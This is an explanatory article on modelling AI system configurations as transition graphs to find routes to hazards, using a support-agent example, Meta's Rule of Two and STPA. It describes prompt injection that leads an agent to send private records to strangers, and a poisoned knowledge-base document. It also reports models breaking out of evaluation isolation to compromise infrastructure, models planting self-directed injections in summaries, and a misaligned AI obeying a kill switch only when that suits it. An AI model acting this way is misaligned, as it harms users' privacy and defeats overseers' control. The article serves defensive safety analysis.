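# Transition graphs of AI system configurations and their use in mapping risk pathways

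## What a transition graph of an AI system is

A transition graph of an AI system has one node for each configuration the system can be in and one edge for each change that can move it from one configuration to another. Developers rarely leave a system the way they first released it. They swap in a newer model, connect a tool, widen a permission, or relax a safeguard that annoyed users. An analyst marks the dangerous configurations and searches for sequences of changes that end in one of them.

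The mathematics behind this method comes from computer science, and the practice of applying it to systems that change while they run comes from software engineering. The method also draws on research on AI agents, mostly from 2026, but no single paper established it for AI.

### Configurations, changes and guards

A configuration is the full set of settings that fixes how an AI system can behave at a given time: its model, prompt, tools, permissions, memory, safeguards and deployment setting. "Full" is meant literally. Two copies of one model, one able to issue refunds and the other only able to read, are in different configurations even if both carry the same version number. Many of the settings sit in the harness, the software around a model that gives it tools, memory, permissions and instructions. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, a survey that covers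 683 papers, write an agent at step t as

Aₜ = (Θₜ, Mₜ, Tₜ, Wₜ)

where Θ stands for the model's own parameters, M for memory and context, T for tools and skills, and W for workflow and the routing of work between agents. Users' requests, files and web pages belong to the environment, outside the tuple.

A configuration is also different from what a program is doing at a given moment. *Agentic Configuration Management (ACM)* (2026), a reference model for governing agent systems, uses "running", "waiting" and "failed" to describe a process, and a separate set of labels to describe the status of a configuration revision. An agent can start and finish a thousand jobs a day and stay on one node of the graph. The distinction is harder to maintain for agents that save their own memories or write their own skills, because their ordinary work changes the configuration, and some edges of the graph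 are changes that no human decided to make.

An edge is a change with a direction, such as an update, a deployment, a new permission, or a rollback. It may have a guard, which is a condition that must hold before the change is allowed, such as a second engineer's signature or a passing test. In Chen and colleagues' formulation, each candidate update must meet an authorization condition before the system commits it. They caution that passing this condition shows compliance only with the controls written into it, which may omit some of what users or the wider system require. The same limitation applies to guards in general.

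A path is a chain of edges, each starting where the last one ended. A configuration is reachable if some sequence of allowed changes leads to it from the starting one. A hazardous configuration is one from which serious harm can follow without any further change to the system. Harm need not have happened yet, and may never happen; the point is that nothing in the settings still stands in its way. (The route from there to actual harm in the world is the business of risk pathway models.)

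### A support agent with two switches

Suppose a company runs an agent that reads customers' emails and looks up their private records. It has two switches. With sending on, the agent can send messages to people outside the company; with sending off, it only writes summaries for staff. With approval on, a person must confirm each thing the agent files or sends; with approval off, nobody does. Everything else stays fixed, so there are four configurations:

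- Sending off, approval on. The company starts here.
- Sending on, approval on. Messages go out, and a person sees each one first.
- Sending off, approval off. Nobody looks, and nothing leaves the company.
- Sending on, approval off. This is the hazardous configuration.

The last configuration is hazardous because anyone can write to a support address. A stranger can email the agent instructions to find another customer's record and send it back, an attack known as prompt injection. If the agent obeys, the stranger gets the record. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution*, note that both OpenAI and Anthropic have shown how untrusted outside content combined with privileged tools can amplify the damage from such attacks. In the other three configurations, either a human reviewer or a missing channel prevents this. The example assumes that reviewers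 do their job, though an inattentive one might approve the message.

Drawn as a diagram, the four nodes form a square. Each side represents flipping one switch, which staff can do in either direction, so the graph has eight directed edges. The start and the hazard are at opposite corners, two changes apart, with a route through each of the other corners. A guard that let staff turn sending on only while approval is on would block one route, but staff could still reach the hazard by turning sending on under approval and then turning approval off.

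### The same thing as a transition system

Computer scientists call this object a transition system. Katoen (2019), in *Model Checking*, a university lecture course, describes it as a directed graph whose nodes represent states and whose edges model changes of state. For present purposes it needs four parts:

T = (C, →, c₀, H)

C is the set of configurations. The transition relation → is a set of ordered pairs of configurations, and c → c′ means that an allowed change leads from c to c′. The starting configuration is c₀, and H is the subset of C that the analyst has marked hazardous. A configuration c is reachable if a finite sequence c₀ → c₁ → … → cₙ = c exists, and Reach(c₀) is the set of all reachable configurations. The safety question is whether Reach(c₀) and H share any member.

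Each configuration of the support agent can be written as two digits. The first is 1 when sending is on, and the second is 1 when approval is *off*. The set of configurations is then C = {00, 10, 01, 11}, the initial configuration is c₀ = 00, and the set of hazardous configurations is H = {11}. Without guards, there is a transition c → c′ whenever c and c′ differ in exactly one digit. The sequences 00 → 10 → 11 and 00 → 01 → 11 both end in H, so the agent can reach a hazardous configuration from its initial one.

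Katoen's definition has more parts, including a name for the action on each edge and a function that assigns each state the basic facts that are true in it. These facts can include "hazardous". Guards appear in what he calls a program graph, where every edge has a condition and an action. "Unfolding" the program graph means listing each combination of location and variable values and keeping only the edges whose conditions hold there, so the resulting graph has no separate guards. If a guard depends on something the configuration does not record, the analyst has to add that fact to the node or treat the edge as open.

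The drawback of transition graphs is their size. A system with N settings, each with k possible values, has up to k^N states. This is the state explosion problem described in Katoen's course. Two on/off switches give four nodes, ten give 1,024, and thirty give more than a billion. An analyst of a real AI system therefore never draws every configuration and has to decide which differences to ignore.

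### Why checking each release is not enough

Most safety checks evaluate one change. For example, *Safe Personal RSI* (2026), a study of personal agents that improve themselves, tests whether a particular prompt update should replace the current harness, with model weights and runtime code held fixed. This is a reasonable way to decide whether to admit an update, but it evaluates only one edge of the graph.

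In March, one team turns off approval for the support agent because staff are tired of confirming internal summaries. Sending is off, so nothing the agent writes can leave the company, and the change passes review. In June, another team turns sending on. Its reviewers try the feature in the standard test setup, where approval is still on, and that change passes too. Both reviews were right about what they tested, but the live system is now in state 11, with sending on and approval off.

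Zhang and colleagues ran an experiment structured almost exactly this way. They took pairs of updates to different parts of an agent's harness (memory, prompts, skills, tools) and ran four configurations for each pair: the original, each update alone, and both together. They counted a pair only if the original was safe and each update alone was safe and no less useful. Combining the updates caused a safety violation in 22 of 157 pairs on the banking tasks of AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents that use tools, in 2 of 11 on Agent-SafetyBench, and in 19 of 1,243 on Agent Security Bench. No attacker had crafted any of the updates. In their example, a prompt update adds a user named Bob to an authorized group, and a memory update adds a bank account to the list that group can use. Either update alone is harmless, but together they give Bob access to the account.

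The experiment also tested triples of updates in which every single update and every pair was safe. All three together failed in 15 of 138 cases on AgentDojo and 3 of 578 on Agent Security Bench, so checking pairs is not enough either. The rates deserve little weight because they differ about tenfold between benchmarks, one of them rests on eleven cases, and all come from a single model, Qwen3-32B. But the experiment shows that the failure happens without anybody trying to cause it.

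Testing the whole resulting system instead of the change would help a lot. In June, a test of the live support agent that included a hostile email could have caught the problem. Such testing still leaves gaps. Zhang and colleagues describe one in which a system retains two updates but no test run uses both, so their unsafe interaction stays hidden until a later task activates them together.

In April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT, markedly sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company often tests many small training adjustments independently, combines them into one model and then evaluates that model for launch. Its early assessment was that several changes that "had looked beneficial individually" may have made the model more sycophantic when combined. The rollout finished on April 25 and a full rollback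 began on April 28. This case only partly supports the argument about combinations, because OpenAI did evaluate the combined model and even tried it on a small group of users, but had no deployment test that tracked sycophancy. A transition graph would not have helped an analyst who had not thought to mark sycophancy as a hazard.

Whole-system tests also tend to cover only the endpoints of a change, not the states in between. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), on AI agents that operate computer networks, points out that a rollout can pass through loops, dead ends for traffic or policy violations before reaching a correct final state. Its remedy is to require the safety conditions to hold at every moment of the rollout. The same problem can arise with the support agent. Suppose the company wants to go from 01, a silent agent without review, to 10, a sending agent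 with review. Both configurations are harmless, but if an engineer turns on sending before approval, the system passes through 11, in which the agent sends without review. That could last a minute or a weekend.

Checking single changes is enough if the starting configuration is safe and every allowed change preserves safety, because then no sequence of allowed changes can end in a hazard. A property preserved in this way is called an invariant. *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (2026) proves a result of this form for systems that swap models or tools or spawn subagents, and describes it as "assumption plumbing, not a standalone adaptation guarantee". The assumption that every allowed change preserves safety is hard to establish, because each kind of change has to lead to a safe configuration from *every* safe configuration where it is allowed. Turning sending on preserves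 safety from 00 but not from 01. A release check normally tries a change from only one starting configuration, so it cannot show that the change preserves safety from all of them.

### Diagrams that look similar

Safety engineers already use fault trees, which start from one undesired event and work backwards to the combinations of faults that would produce it. For the support agent, the top event could be "a stranger receives a private record", which requires four conditions to hold together: a hostile email arrives, the agent obeys it, sending is on, and approval is off. This tree is correct and helps in deciding which nodes of the transition graph to mark, but an ordinary fault tree doesn't show how sending came to be on and approval off, or in what order. Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues (2002) also stress in *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications*, NASA's manual on the technique,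 that a tree includes only faults that contribute to its one top event, and of those only the ones the analyst judges realistic. Dynamic fault trees, which the handbook also covers, are closer to transition graphs. They model failures that depend on order, and the handbook shows how to convert them into Markov models, which are themselves graphs of states and transitions with probabilities or rates attached.

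A graph of an agent's actions within a task is easier to confuse with a transition graph of configurations, because the mathematics is identical. *A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents* (2026) defines a transition system for agents that reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Each transition is a single operation, such as listing the tools, calling one or reading a file, and a sequence of operations makes up an interaction. In such a graph, the attack on the support agent is a path in which the agent reads the email, looks up the record and sends it. In the transition graph of configurations, the whole attack takes place within node 11. If an agent can alter its own permissions during a task, however, that operation is also a transition between configurations.

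*Institutional AI* (2026) describes a similar structure from AI governance, the "governance graph". Each of its states has a capability profile that limits what an agent may do there, much as a configuration does. Its transitions differ from those in a transition graph, where a guard only permits a change that somebody may or may not make. In a governance graph, a monitor watches signals such as price patterns and communication logs, and the agent moves to another state, such as a more restricted one, when a trigger condition comes true.

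Each node in a transition graph is a way of setting up one particular system. Writers on existential risk sometimes also draw the future as a path through a space of states, with distance to catastrophe as a coordinate. But those are states of the world, which no operator can set.

### Where the method comes from

Gregor von Bochmann introduced reachability analysis in 1978 to check communication protocols, the rules by which computers exchange messages. The analyst models each party as a small machine that changes state when it sends or receives something. A global state consists of the state of every party plus the messages in transit. The analyst follows every possible sequence of steps from the initial global state and looks for flaws such as deadlock, in which all parties wait for a message and none is in transit. Parties can deadlock even when each one looks sensible by itself. State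 explosion also affected this method. Two parties with 100 states each, and up to two messages of ten types travelling in each direction, allow more than 100 million global states.

Software engineers later faced the same question when replacing parts of a running program. Jeff Kramer and Jeff Magee published an influential paper on managing such changes in 1990. *Adding Safeness to Dynamic Adaptation Techniques*, by Zhang, Yang and colleagues at Michigan State University, then used a graph close to the one described here. Its nodes were safe configurations, and its edges were the insertion, removal or replacement of components.

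The AI literature adds the view that the change itself needs checking, which Chen and colleagues call state-transition safety, and evidence about how agents behave after updates. The search, the guards and the idea of an invariant come from the older fields. In those fields, an analyst can see a deadlock in the description of a global state, but an agent's settings don't show whether it will obey a hostile email. The analyst therefore needs tests and judgement to mark the hazardous nodes before any search can begin.

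## Deciding which configurations are hazardous

An analyst marks the hazardous nodes of a transition graph with a test that classifies any configuration as hazardous or not, including ones nobody has built yet. Safety engineers start with a list of the harms they want to prevent. They ask what state the system would have to be in for each harm to follow, then look at which settings put it in that state. Starting with the alarming settings would rule out little, because nearly every useful setting is alarming in some combination.

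### Working back from a loss

*STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) sets out this procedure for System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a hazard analysis method common in aviation, defence and car-making. It calls the harms losses, and a loss can be anything a stakeholder finds unacceptable, from deaths to a leak of sensitive information. A hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss if conditions outside the system are at their worst. In the handbook's example, a nuclear power plant releases radioactive material. Whether the release kills anyone depends on the wind and the location of the nearest city, which the plant's engineers don't control. They do control whether the plant releases the material, so the release is the hazard.

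Because this definition assumes a worst-case environment, an analyst can mark a node as hazardous without estimating how often hostile emails arrive, and can leave such estimates until likelihoods are added. The definition also limits hazards to states that operators never want. "Aircraft in flight" can lead to a loss, but Leveson and Thomas exclude it because otherwise nobody would build aircraft. Similarly, "the agent reads customers' emails" is not a hazard for a support agent, since reading them is its job.

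In *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, Chin (2025) defines a hazard as a potential source of harm, an event as an occurrence or a change in circumstances, and a consequence as what the event leads to. For the support agent, the hazard is a configuration in which the agent can send private records to strangers without anyone checking. The event is a stranger's email that gets the agent to send a customer's record, and the consequence is that the stranger has the record. Only the hazard is a property of the settings, so the test should leave out the event and the consequence.

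In symbols, a test is a function h that takes a configuration c and returns 1 if c is hazardous and 0 if not. An analyst who cares about several losses writes one function for each, and the hazardous set H contains every configuration for which at least one function returns 1:

H = {c ∈ C : h₁(c) = 1 or h₂(c) = 1 or … or hₘ(c) = 1}

Leveson and Thomas advise keeping the list to about seven to ten hazards. They also advise against the word "unsafe", because "the agent is in an unsafe state" doesn't specify what to check. The list should also leave out causes. "The reviewer is distracted" is only one reason a leak might go unnoticed, and a test for distraction would miss a leak that goes unnoticed because the reviewer is on holiday.

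### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) supplies a ready-made test for the harms of prompt injection. An agent may have at most two of these properties within a session:

- [A] It can process untrustworthy inputs.
- [B] It can access sensitive systems or private data.
- [C] It can change state or communicate externally.

A session here means a run that starts with a fresh context window, the text a model has in front of it as it works. An agent that needs all three properties in one session should not run on its own. A person has to approve its actions, or some other reliable check has to take the person's place. If S stands for that supervision, the test is:

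h(c) = 1 exactly when A and B and C hold and S does not

The rule builds on an earlier one from *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, in which the programmer Simon Willison (2025) warned against combining private data, untrusted content and external communication. That combination lets an attacker steal data, but the attacker may also want the agent to delete, buy or overwrite something. In *New prompt injection papers*, Willison (2025) credits Meta with covering these attacks by adding "change state" to [C].

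The formula leaves out how well the model resists injection, and Willison's post also explains why that is wise. In October 2025, fourteen researchers, some from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, published attacks on twelve defences against prompt injection and jailbreaking. They adapted each attack to the defence and got past most of them more than 90% of the time, although most of the defences had shown attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. A test that counted an injection filter as a safeguard would have marked many vulnerable agents as safe.

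The support agent reads strangers' emails and looks up private records in all four configurations, so it has [A] and [B] in each. Turning on sending adds [C], and approval counts as supervision. The formula therefore returns 1 only for configuration 11, where the agent sends without review.

That result depends on what counts as changing state. A commentary on the security blog mbgsec, also titled *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), raises the question of whether [C] includes the agent's internal state. Meta's diagram describes [C] as including write actions that overwrite or change state, and the support agent writes summaries into the company's files even when it cannot send. With approval off, nobody checks these summaries. On this broad reading, 01 is also hazardous. It is only one change away from the start, so the team created a hazard as soon as it dropped approval in March. On a narrow reading,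 01 is not hazardous. The list of losses can settle which reading to use. If staff issue refunds based on a summary, a stranger who can dictate the summary can take money from the company, and 01 belongs in H. If staff only skim the summaries, it probably doesn't.

The other two letters need the same care, because developers mostly narrow a property instead of removing it. Meta's example is Email-Bot, an assistant that manages a user's inbox. It becomes a [BC] agent if it reads only emails from trustworthy senders, such as close friends, and an [AB] agent if it sends only to trusted recipients or only after a person has checked the draft. These designs are sensible, but each depends on a judgement about whom to trust. If an attacker takes over a close friend's account, the [BC] agent regains [A] without any change to its settings.

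### Willison's objection

Meta's original diagram labelled every pair of properties "safe". Willison liked the rule but disputed this label. He argued that an agent can do harm without access to anything private if it takes in untrusted text and can change things. He added that an exception for this pair would spoil the rule's simplicity. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that [B] covers every sensitive system, not only private data. An agent without [B] can write and communicate freely, "but not with any systems that matter", for instance because it runs in a tight sandbox. Meta also changed the label from "safe" to "lower risk".

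The reply saves the rule, but if [B] means access to anything that matters, an agent without [B] can do no serious harm more or less by definition, and the hard part is deciding what matters. Ayzenberg's comment counts only critical security outcomes for the agent's user. But Meta's example of an [AC] agent is a research assistant that fills out forms and sends requests to arbitrary web addresses. An attacker who hijacked it could flood a stranger's website with junk, and the user might never notice. Meta lists spam among the threats that the rule leaves open. So an analyst who counts harm to outsiders as a loss should mark some [AC] configurations as hazardous, and Willison is right on that point.

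The Rule of Two also misses some hazards in [BC] agents. Meta describes a coding agent that changes production systems at high speed with little human involvement and reads only filtered data. If the filter works, attackers can't reach the agent, but the agent can still wipe a database by mistake. Meta says the rule does not cover agents' mistakes or excessive privileges. The rule is therefore one hᵢ among several. It is useful because an engineer can check most of it from the settings without running the model.

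### A switch that must not go back

Meta allows an agent to change configuration mid-session. In its example, an agent starts in [AC], browsing the web with no access to anything private. It then makes a "one-way switch to [B]", losing the ability to communicate as it gains access to internal systems. Meta states only the principle, which is to keep an attack from completing the chain from untrusted input through sensitive access to outside communication.

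[A] probably still applies at this point. The agent can no longer fetch new pages, but the pages it has already read are still in its context, and one of them may contain an instruction to look for customer lists and post them somewhere. The agent could act on that instruction at any later step, so the accurate label after the switch is [AB]. The switch is still acceptable, because the rule allows two properties. But if the configuration is labeled [B], an engineer could turn communication back on, expecting a harmless [BC] agent, and get one with all three properties.

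Restoring the original settings is no safer:

| Moment | Settings allow | Already in the context | Properties in effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browsing the web | A, C | Web text | A, C |
| After the switch | B | Web text, then private data | A, B |
| Switch reversed | A, C | Web text and private data | A, B, C |
| New session, nothing carried over | A, C | Nothing | A, C |

The first and third rows have identical settings, and only the third is hazardous. To catch the difference, an analyst needs two more facts. Let u be 1 if untrusted text has entered the context since the last fresh start, and let p be 1 if private data has. The corrected test is:

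h(c) = 1 exactly when (A or u) and (B or p) and C hold and S does not

Within a session, u and p can go from 0 to 1 and never back. That is why the switch has to be one-way.

Even the forward switch is safe only under two conditions that Meta's sentence does not specify. The agent must lose communication before it gains internal access, or it will briefly have all three properties. It must also be unable to write to the internal systems, because [C] includes changing state, and the agent could follow an injected instruction to delete records without any outside channel.

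A fresh session resets u and p only if the agent carries nothing over. An agent that saves notes to long-term memory may save the attacker's instruction with them. Deleting the old pages partway through a session is also unreliable, because an instruction can survive in the summary an agent writes when it runs out of room in its context, a step known as compaction. The instruction doesn't have to come from an attacker. In 2026, on his “prompt-injection” tag page, Willison highlighted a report by OpenAI that some of its models, while in training, had put prompt injections aimed at themselves into these summaries.

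### Following a hazard out into the world

A system's settings can directly permit the theft of a customer record, but many steps may lie between an AI model's settings and a catastrophe, most of them in places like power grids and laboratories. In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) model the whole route, which they call a risk pathway. They adapt a technique from nuclear power and aerospace, and assign rough bands of likelihood and severity to the results.

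A pathway begins with a source aspect of the system, which can be a capability, an area of knowledge, or an affordance (something that lets the system act, such as internet access). It passes through a hazard close to the source, some intermediate steps, and a last hazard just before the harm. Mechanisms called propagation operators carry or amplify the risk along the way. The pathway ends in a terminal aspect, the part of the world that suffers harm.

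Wisakanto and colleagues illustrate this with a system that answers queries from a knowledge base. The source aspect is the system's ability to take in outside documents. The first hazard is that a malicious actor could therefore write a document with hidden instructions. The system processes and stores the document. When an ordinary query later retrieves it, the agent follows the instructions and forwards sensitive data to someone who should not have it, harming people's privacy.

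Only part of this story belongs on a transition graph. The permission to take in outside documents is a setting, while the malicious actor, the query and the breach are events in the world. Storing the poisoned document does belong on the graph, because memory is part of the configuration. It is an edge with no guard, which an outsider can take at any time. It is better to mark as hazardous the earlier configuration, in which the system accepts outside documents and the agent may send data without review, than to mark only the poisoned configurations. Nobody can list every poisoned document in advance, and the operators may not notice when one arrives. This choice stretches the definition of a hazardous configuration a little. "Without any further change to the system" has to mean without any further change by the people who run it, and changes that outsiders can make at will count as part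 of the worst-case surroundings.

Wisakanto and colleagues trace pathways in both directions. Forward chaining starts from the system. For example, advanced reasoning lets it exploit a software vulnerability, which disrupts critical infrastructure and so harms society. Backward chaining starts from a harm. Mass manipulation, for instance, would require advanced psychological modelling, which would require sophisticated reasoning and knowledge of human behaviour. Backward chaining is more useful for writing a hazard test because it produces a list of conditions that must all hold at once. Forward chaining can find harms that nobody thought to put on the list of losses.

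To find the conditions, assessors raise one aspect at a time to the highest level plausible for the system, hold everything else fixed, and ask what new harms become possible. Then they try combinations. For example, advanced logical reasoning, detailed knowledge of cybersecurity and privileged access to systems could together allow sophisticated attack planning that would not be possible without all three.

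That has the same form as the Rule of Two, with three conditions that are hazardous only in combination. Unlike the conditions in the Rule of Two, however, reasoning ability and cybersecurity knowledge do not appear in any settings file, so the analyst has to infer them from evaluations of the model. Wisakanto and colleagues point out that evaluations establish only a lower limit on what a model can do. A positive result therefore shows that the model has the capability, but a negative result may only mean that nobody has found it yet.

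### One pathway to loss of control

Chin adopts the idea of a risk pathway and applies it to six catastrophic risks. In the pathway for sudden loss of control, the hazard is an AI with superintelligent capabilities, the event is the AI creating bioweapons and building drones, and the consequence is human extinction. A developer first builds and deploys the superintelligent model. Because the model is both misaligned and highly competent, it then makes its own plans and carries them out in the physical world. Chin took the scenario from a work of fiction and acknowledges that some readers will find the details unrealistic.

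The transition graph covers this pathway up to deployment. Its nodes can record which model is running, what the model has permission to control, and whether anyone monitors it. After deployment the configuration may not change, because the drones, the pathogens and the deaths are events that could all occur while the system stays at a single node. Chin puts the safeguards for this pathway mainly at the early end, and would have developers halt when models approach dangerous levels of automated research and development. On the graph, that is a guard on the edges that lead to more capable models. The guard needs a measurable threshold, because "superintelligent", like "unsafe", is not a configuration setting.

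Chin's pathway for gradual loss of control includes no configuration that a graph of one system could mark as hazardous. In this pathway, AI becomes good at many tasks, its use spreads, people lose the jobs that paid for their basic needs, and they eventually lose their autonomy. Chin names AIs with general capabilities as the hazard, but describes them as largely desirable. By Leveson and Thomas's criteria they are not a hazard, since they resemble "aircraft in flight". Every company's configuration could pass every sensible test, and their combined effect could still be harmful.

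A hazardous node on its own is also weak evidence of catastrophe. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) describe a sequence from a hazardous process involving AI to real-world effects, large-scale spread, failed intervention, catastrophe for civilisation, failed recovery and finally an existential outcome. They insist that each step needs its own argument and that evidence for one does not carry over to the next. They add that some steps can happen together and that a pathway can begin partway along. For instance, human misuse may start with a system that works exactly as its makers intended.

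### Hazards as failures of control

In the configurations so far, a safeguard such as approval has been either on or off. Engineers who use STPA want to know whether anybody is really in control. They model a system as loops in which a controller (a person, a program or an organisation) issues control actions to a process and gets feedback from it. The controller chooses its actions using a process model, which is its beliefs about the process. According to *STPA intro* (Thomas, 2018), a process model contains the current state of the system, the ways that state can change, and the required relationships among the system's variables.

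STPA has four steps. Analysts agree on the losses and hazards, draw the control loops, look for control actions that would lead to a hazard, and work out why a controller might issue them or why a safe command might have no effect. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to AI and describes four ways for a control action to be unsafe: the controller fails to take it when necessary, or takes it when unnecessary, at the wrong time, or for the wrong length of time.

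For the support agent, the reviewer is the controller, the draft on the screen is the feedback, and rejecting the draft is the control action. The reviewer may fail to reject a leak because the screen hides attachments, or because two hundred harmless drafts came before it. In that case, configuration 10, with sending and approval both on, is also hazardous. Meta similarly concedes that a user may blindly confirm a warning. The S in the formula should therefore hold only if the reviewer sees enough, has enough time and can stop the message, which is much harder to check than whether a switch is on.

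Barrett and colleagues give an example closer to loss of control, in which the control action is a kill switch. The AI's goals differ from those its designer intended and its operator assumes. It obeys a control action only when obeying helps, or at least does not hinder, those goals. The operator's process model is wrong, so the operator does not use the switch or uses it for the wrong length of time, even though an inspection of the configuration would find the switch correctly installed.

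They worked this out for a simple case, in which a human oversees a process that contains an AI during normal operation. They leave out AI systems that modify their own training, interactions between several agents, and people who sabotage the controls. They accept that no hazard analysis method, including theirs, can guarantee a complete list of hazards.

### Why STPA's users distrust chains of causes

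Older methods explain an accident as a chain in which one failure triggers the next, and prevent it by strengthening a part or putting a barrier between two links. Leveson (2026), in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, argues that this misses many modern accidents. One of her cases is the 2014 explosion at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, the Netherlands. Operators were restarting a reactor after replacing its catalyst pellets. They warmed it up with ethylbenzene, which unexpectedly reacted with the pellets and gave off gas. A protection system shut to keep liquid out of the flare, where the plant burns off waste gas, but this also trapped the gas inside. The pressure rose too fast for the relief devices, and the reactor exploded.

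The safeguards, including the protection system and the relief valves, all worked as designed until the pressure burst the vessels. Scientists had once shown that the catalyst did not react with ethylbenzene, but the catalyst's composition had changed over the years and nobody had repeated the tests. The operators saw alarms and pressure fluctuations and thought they were normal for a restart.

Leveson and Thomas write that an analyst who breaks a system into parts or events assumes that the parts behave the same alone as in the whole, that there are no feedback loops, and that it is enough to examine interactions in pairs. The last assumption already fails for AI agents, as Zhang and colleagues found with their triples of harness updates.

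*Engineering a Safer World*, a 2026 essay that takes its title from a book by Leveson, applies this thinking to AI and concludes that no disaster has a single root cause. It treats loss of control as a series of breaches, each of which makes the next easier. For example, if AI does more of a lab's research, fewer people remain who could spot a problem or blow the whistle.

The evidence for how much more STPA finds in practice is weaker than its users suggest. Leveson and Thomas report that it beat the older methods in every comparison, but they are promoting their own method. Leveson herself says there are very few scientific comparisons of STPA with HAZOP, the process industry's usual method.

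### How far a graph escapes the objection

Unlike a chain, a transition graph can hold loops and any number of paths into the same hazard. The support agent has two routes into 11, so it would be wrong to call either the March change or the June change the root cause. A graph can also show hazards that arise without any part breaking. A graph of the Moerdijk plant could include a node for "new catalyst, old test results, reactor warming up", reached through ordinary purchasing and maintenance decisions.

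This addresses the complaint about chains, but it would not have prevented the accident at the plant. According to Leveson, everyone involved believed that ethylbenzene would not react with the catalyst. An analyst who shared that belief would have drawn the node and marked it safe. It would have been better to use a cruder test that returns yes whenever a component has changed since the safety tests that relied on it. Leveson proposes a similar check for changes in the catalyst as a warning indicator.

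The graph can also include mistaken beliefs if each node pairs the actual configuration with the one the operators believe they have. After the March change, the support agent's second team was at (01, 00), because approval was off and they thought it was on. Turning on sending took them to (11, 10), where the agent could send without review but they believed review was still on. A graph of single configurations shows the same hazard but not why nobody hurried to fix it. Using pairs makes the graph larger, since n configurations give n² pairs. Four configurations give 16 pairs, and 1,024 give more than a million.

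Much like the process model that Thomas describes, a transition graph includes a current state and the ways it can change. Operators could use the graph as their process model, but if the system changed and nobody updated the graph, it would mislead them as other outdated process models do.

Time is a more serious problem. Two of the four kinds of unsafe control action that Barrett and colleagues list concern timing and duration, which they single out as especially hard when an AI works faster than the people overseeing it. A plain graph with an edge from "running" to "shut down" shows only that shutdown is possible. The graph is the same whether the operator needs a second or an hour, but the difference matters a great deal if an agent can copy a database in a minute. An analyst can add a clock to the nodes, but this multiplies the number of nodes again.

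A transition graph can represent only part of the vicious cycles in *Engineering a Safer World*. A lab can record how many people review its AI's research and treat each cut in that number as an edge. But no node will show whether the regulator still has enough staff to read what those reviewers write, because that is not a setting of the AI system.

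## Choosing what each node records

The hazard tests so far depend on whether sending and approval are on, whether untrusted text has entered the context, and, in one case, what the operators believe. None of them uses the language of the interface or the name of the team that pays for the servers. A node should record everything that a hazard test, a guard or a rollback uses, and nothing else.

If a guard lets staff enable sending for the support agent only after a security review, the node has to record whether that review took place, even though this doesn't affect what the agent does. A rollback needs the old versions themselves, so a node that records only that the prompt changed in June can't be used to restore the May prompt.

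Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, reach a similar rule in asking when a user's permission to an agent should survive changes to that agent. Under their rule, a change matters if the changed component can influence a protected action, and a change in bytes alone is not enough. A web page that informs one answer may therefore be irrelevant, but the same text matters once the agent saves it as a standing instruction.

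Fields that sound alike should also stay separate if they can fail separately, which is the test Gertler, Novelli and Floridi (2026) apply to components in *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness*. A sandbox limits what an agent's code can reach, while permissions determine what the agent may do inside those limits without asking. An agent in an intact sandbox can still delete the project it is working on, and strict approval rules cannot contain a process that has escaped the sandbox. A single field reading "security: on" would hide which of these failures is possible. The paper also requires a component to recur across systems, because it aims to compare products. Someone drawing a graph of one unusual system should ignore that requirement and keep the unusual field.

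### Two published state descriptions

*Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (Goel, 2026) describes an agent as A = (M, T, E, P), where M is the language model, T the tools, E the execution environment and P the agent's authority and privileges. The separate terms for E and P reflect the paper's main concern, that agents in the cloud inherit passwords and network access from wherever they run. Chen and colleagues designed their tuple, (Θ, M, T, W), to track what an agent learns, so it includes terms for memory (also written M) and workflow.

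| What an analyst may need | Place in (M, T, E, P) | Place in (Θ, M, T, W) |
|---|---|---|
| Model | M | Θ |
| Tools | T | T |
| Saved memory | No term of its own | M |
| Credentials and permissions | P and E | Mostly T |
| Safeguards | No term of its own | Scattered: classifiers in Θ, approval rules in W |
| Who can use the system | None | None |
| Deployment status | None | A separate term, outside the tuple |

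The missing term for safeguards matters even in Goel's own small experiment. An agent running on GPT-5.1 leaked secrets through a pipeline script in all ten runs, but in none after Goel added a check on the scripts. Someone could record that check under E or P, but if it is recorded under neither, the setups with and without it share a node. Chen and colleagues do include places for safeguards, but a hazard test for whether anything checks an agent's messages would have to search several of them.

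Deployment status can matter just as much. In July 2026, during internal cybersecurity evaluations, OpenAI's models broke out of their isolation and compromised parts of the company's research infrastructure and some outside systems. Gertler and colleagues report that those evaluations ran without the safeguards of OpenAI's deployed products. In a test OpenAI built afterwards, a production harness and system prompt could reduce the models' measured tendency to attack systems outside the task more than a hundredfold. That figure applies to one evaluation, but a graph that recorded only the model would use the same node for both conditions.

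Each node should record the audience because it directly affects the hazard test. A support agent that only staff can write to may not have property [A], untrustworthy inputs, but it gains that property when the company publishes the agent's address.

Zhang and Zhang use a longer list: model, harness, persistent knowledge, capabilities, delegation to other agents, task phase, and enforcement, which covers approval rules, sandboxes and logging. They point out that a change of task phase, such as from testing code to publishing it, can let an agent do more damage even though every component stays the same. But if each phase were a node, an agent would keep moving between nodes during ordinary work. A reasonable compromise is to record the phase only where the permissions change with it.

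### The same weights in different configurations

People often identify an AI system by its model, as in "we run Opus 4.5". Claude Opus 4.5 solved 12% of the programming tasks in SWE-Bench Mobile in one harness and 2% in another, according to figures that Gertler and colleagues cite. Users can notice such differences without knowing their source. In spring 2026, they complained for six weeks about the quality of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. The model's weights had not changed, and InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports that the cause was three changes to the product around the model, one of which lowered the default reasoning effort.

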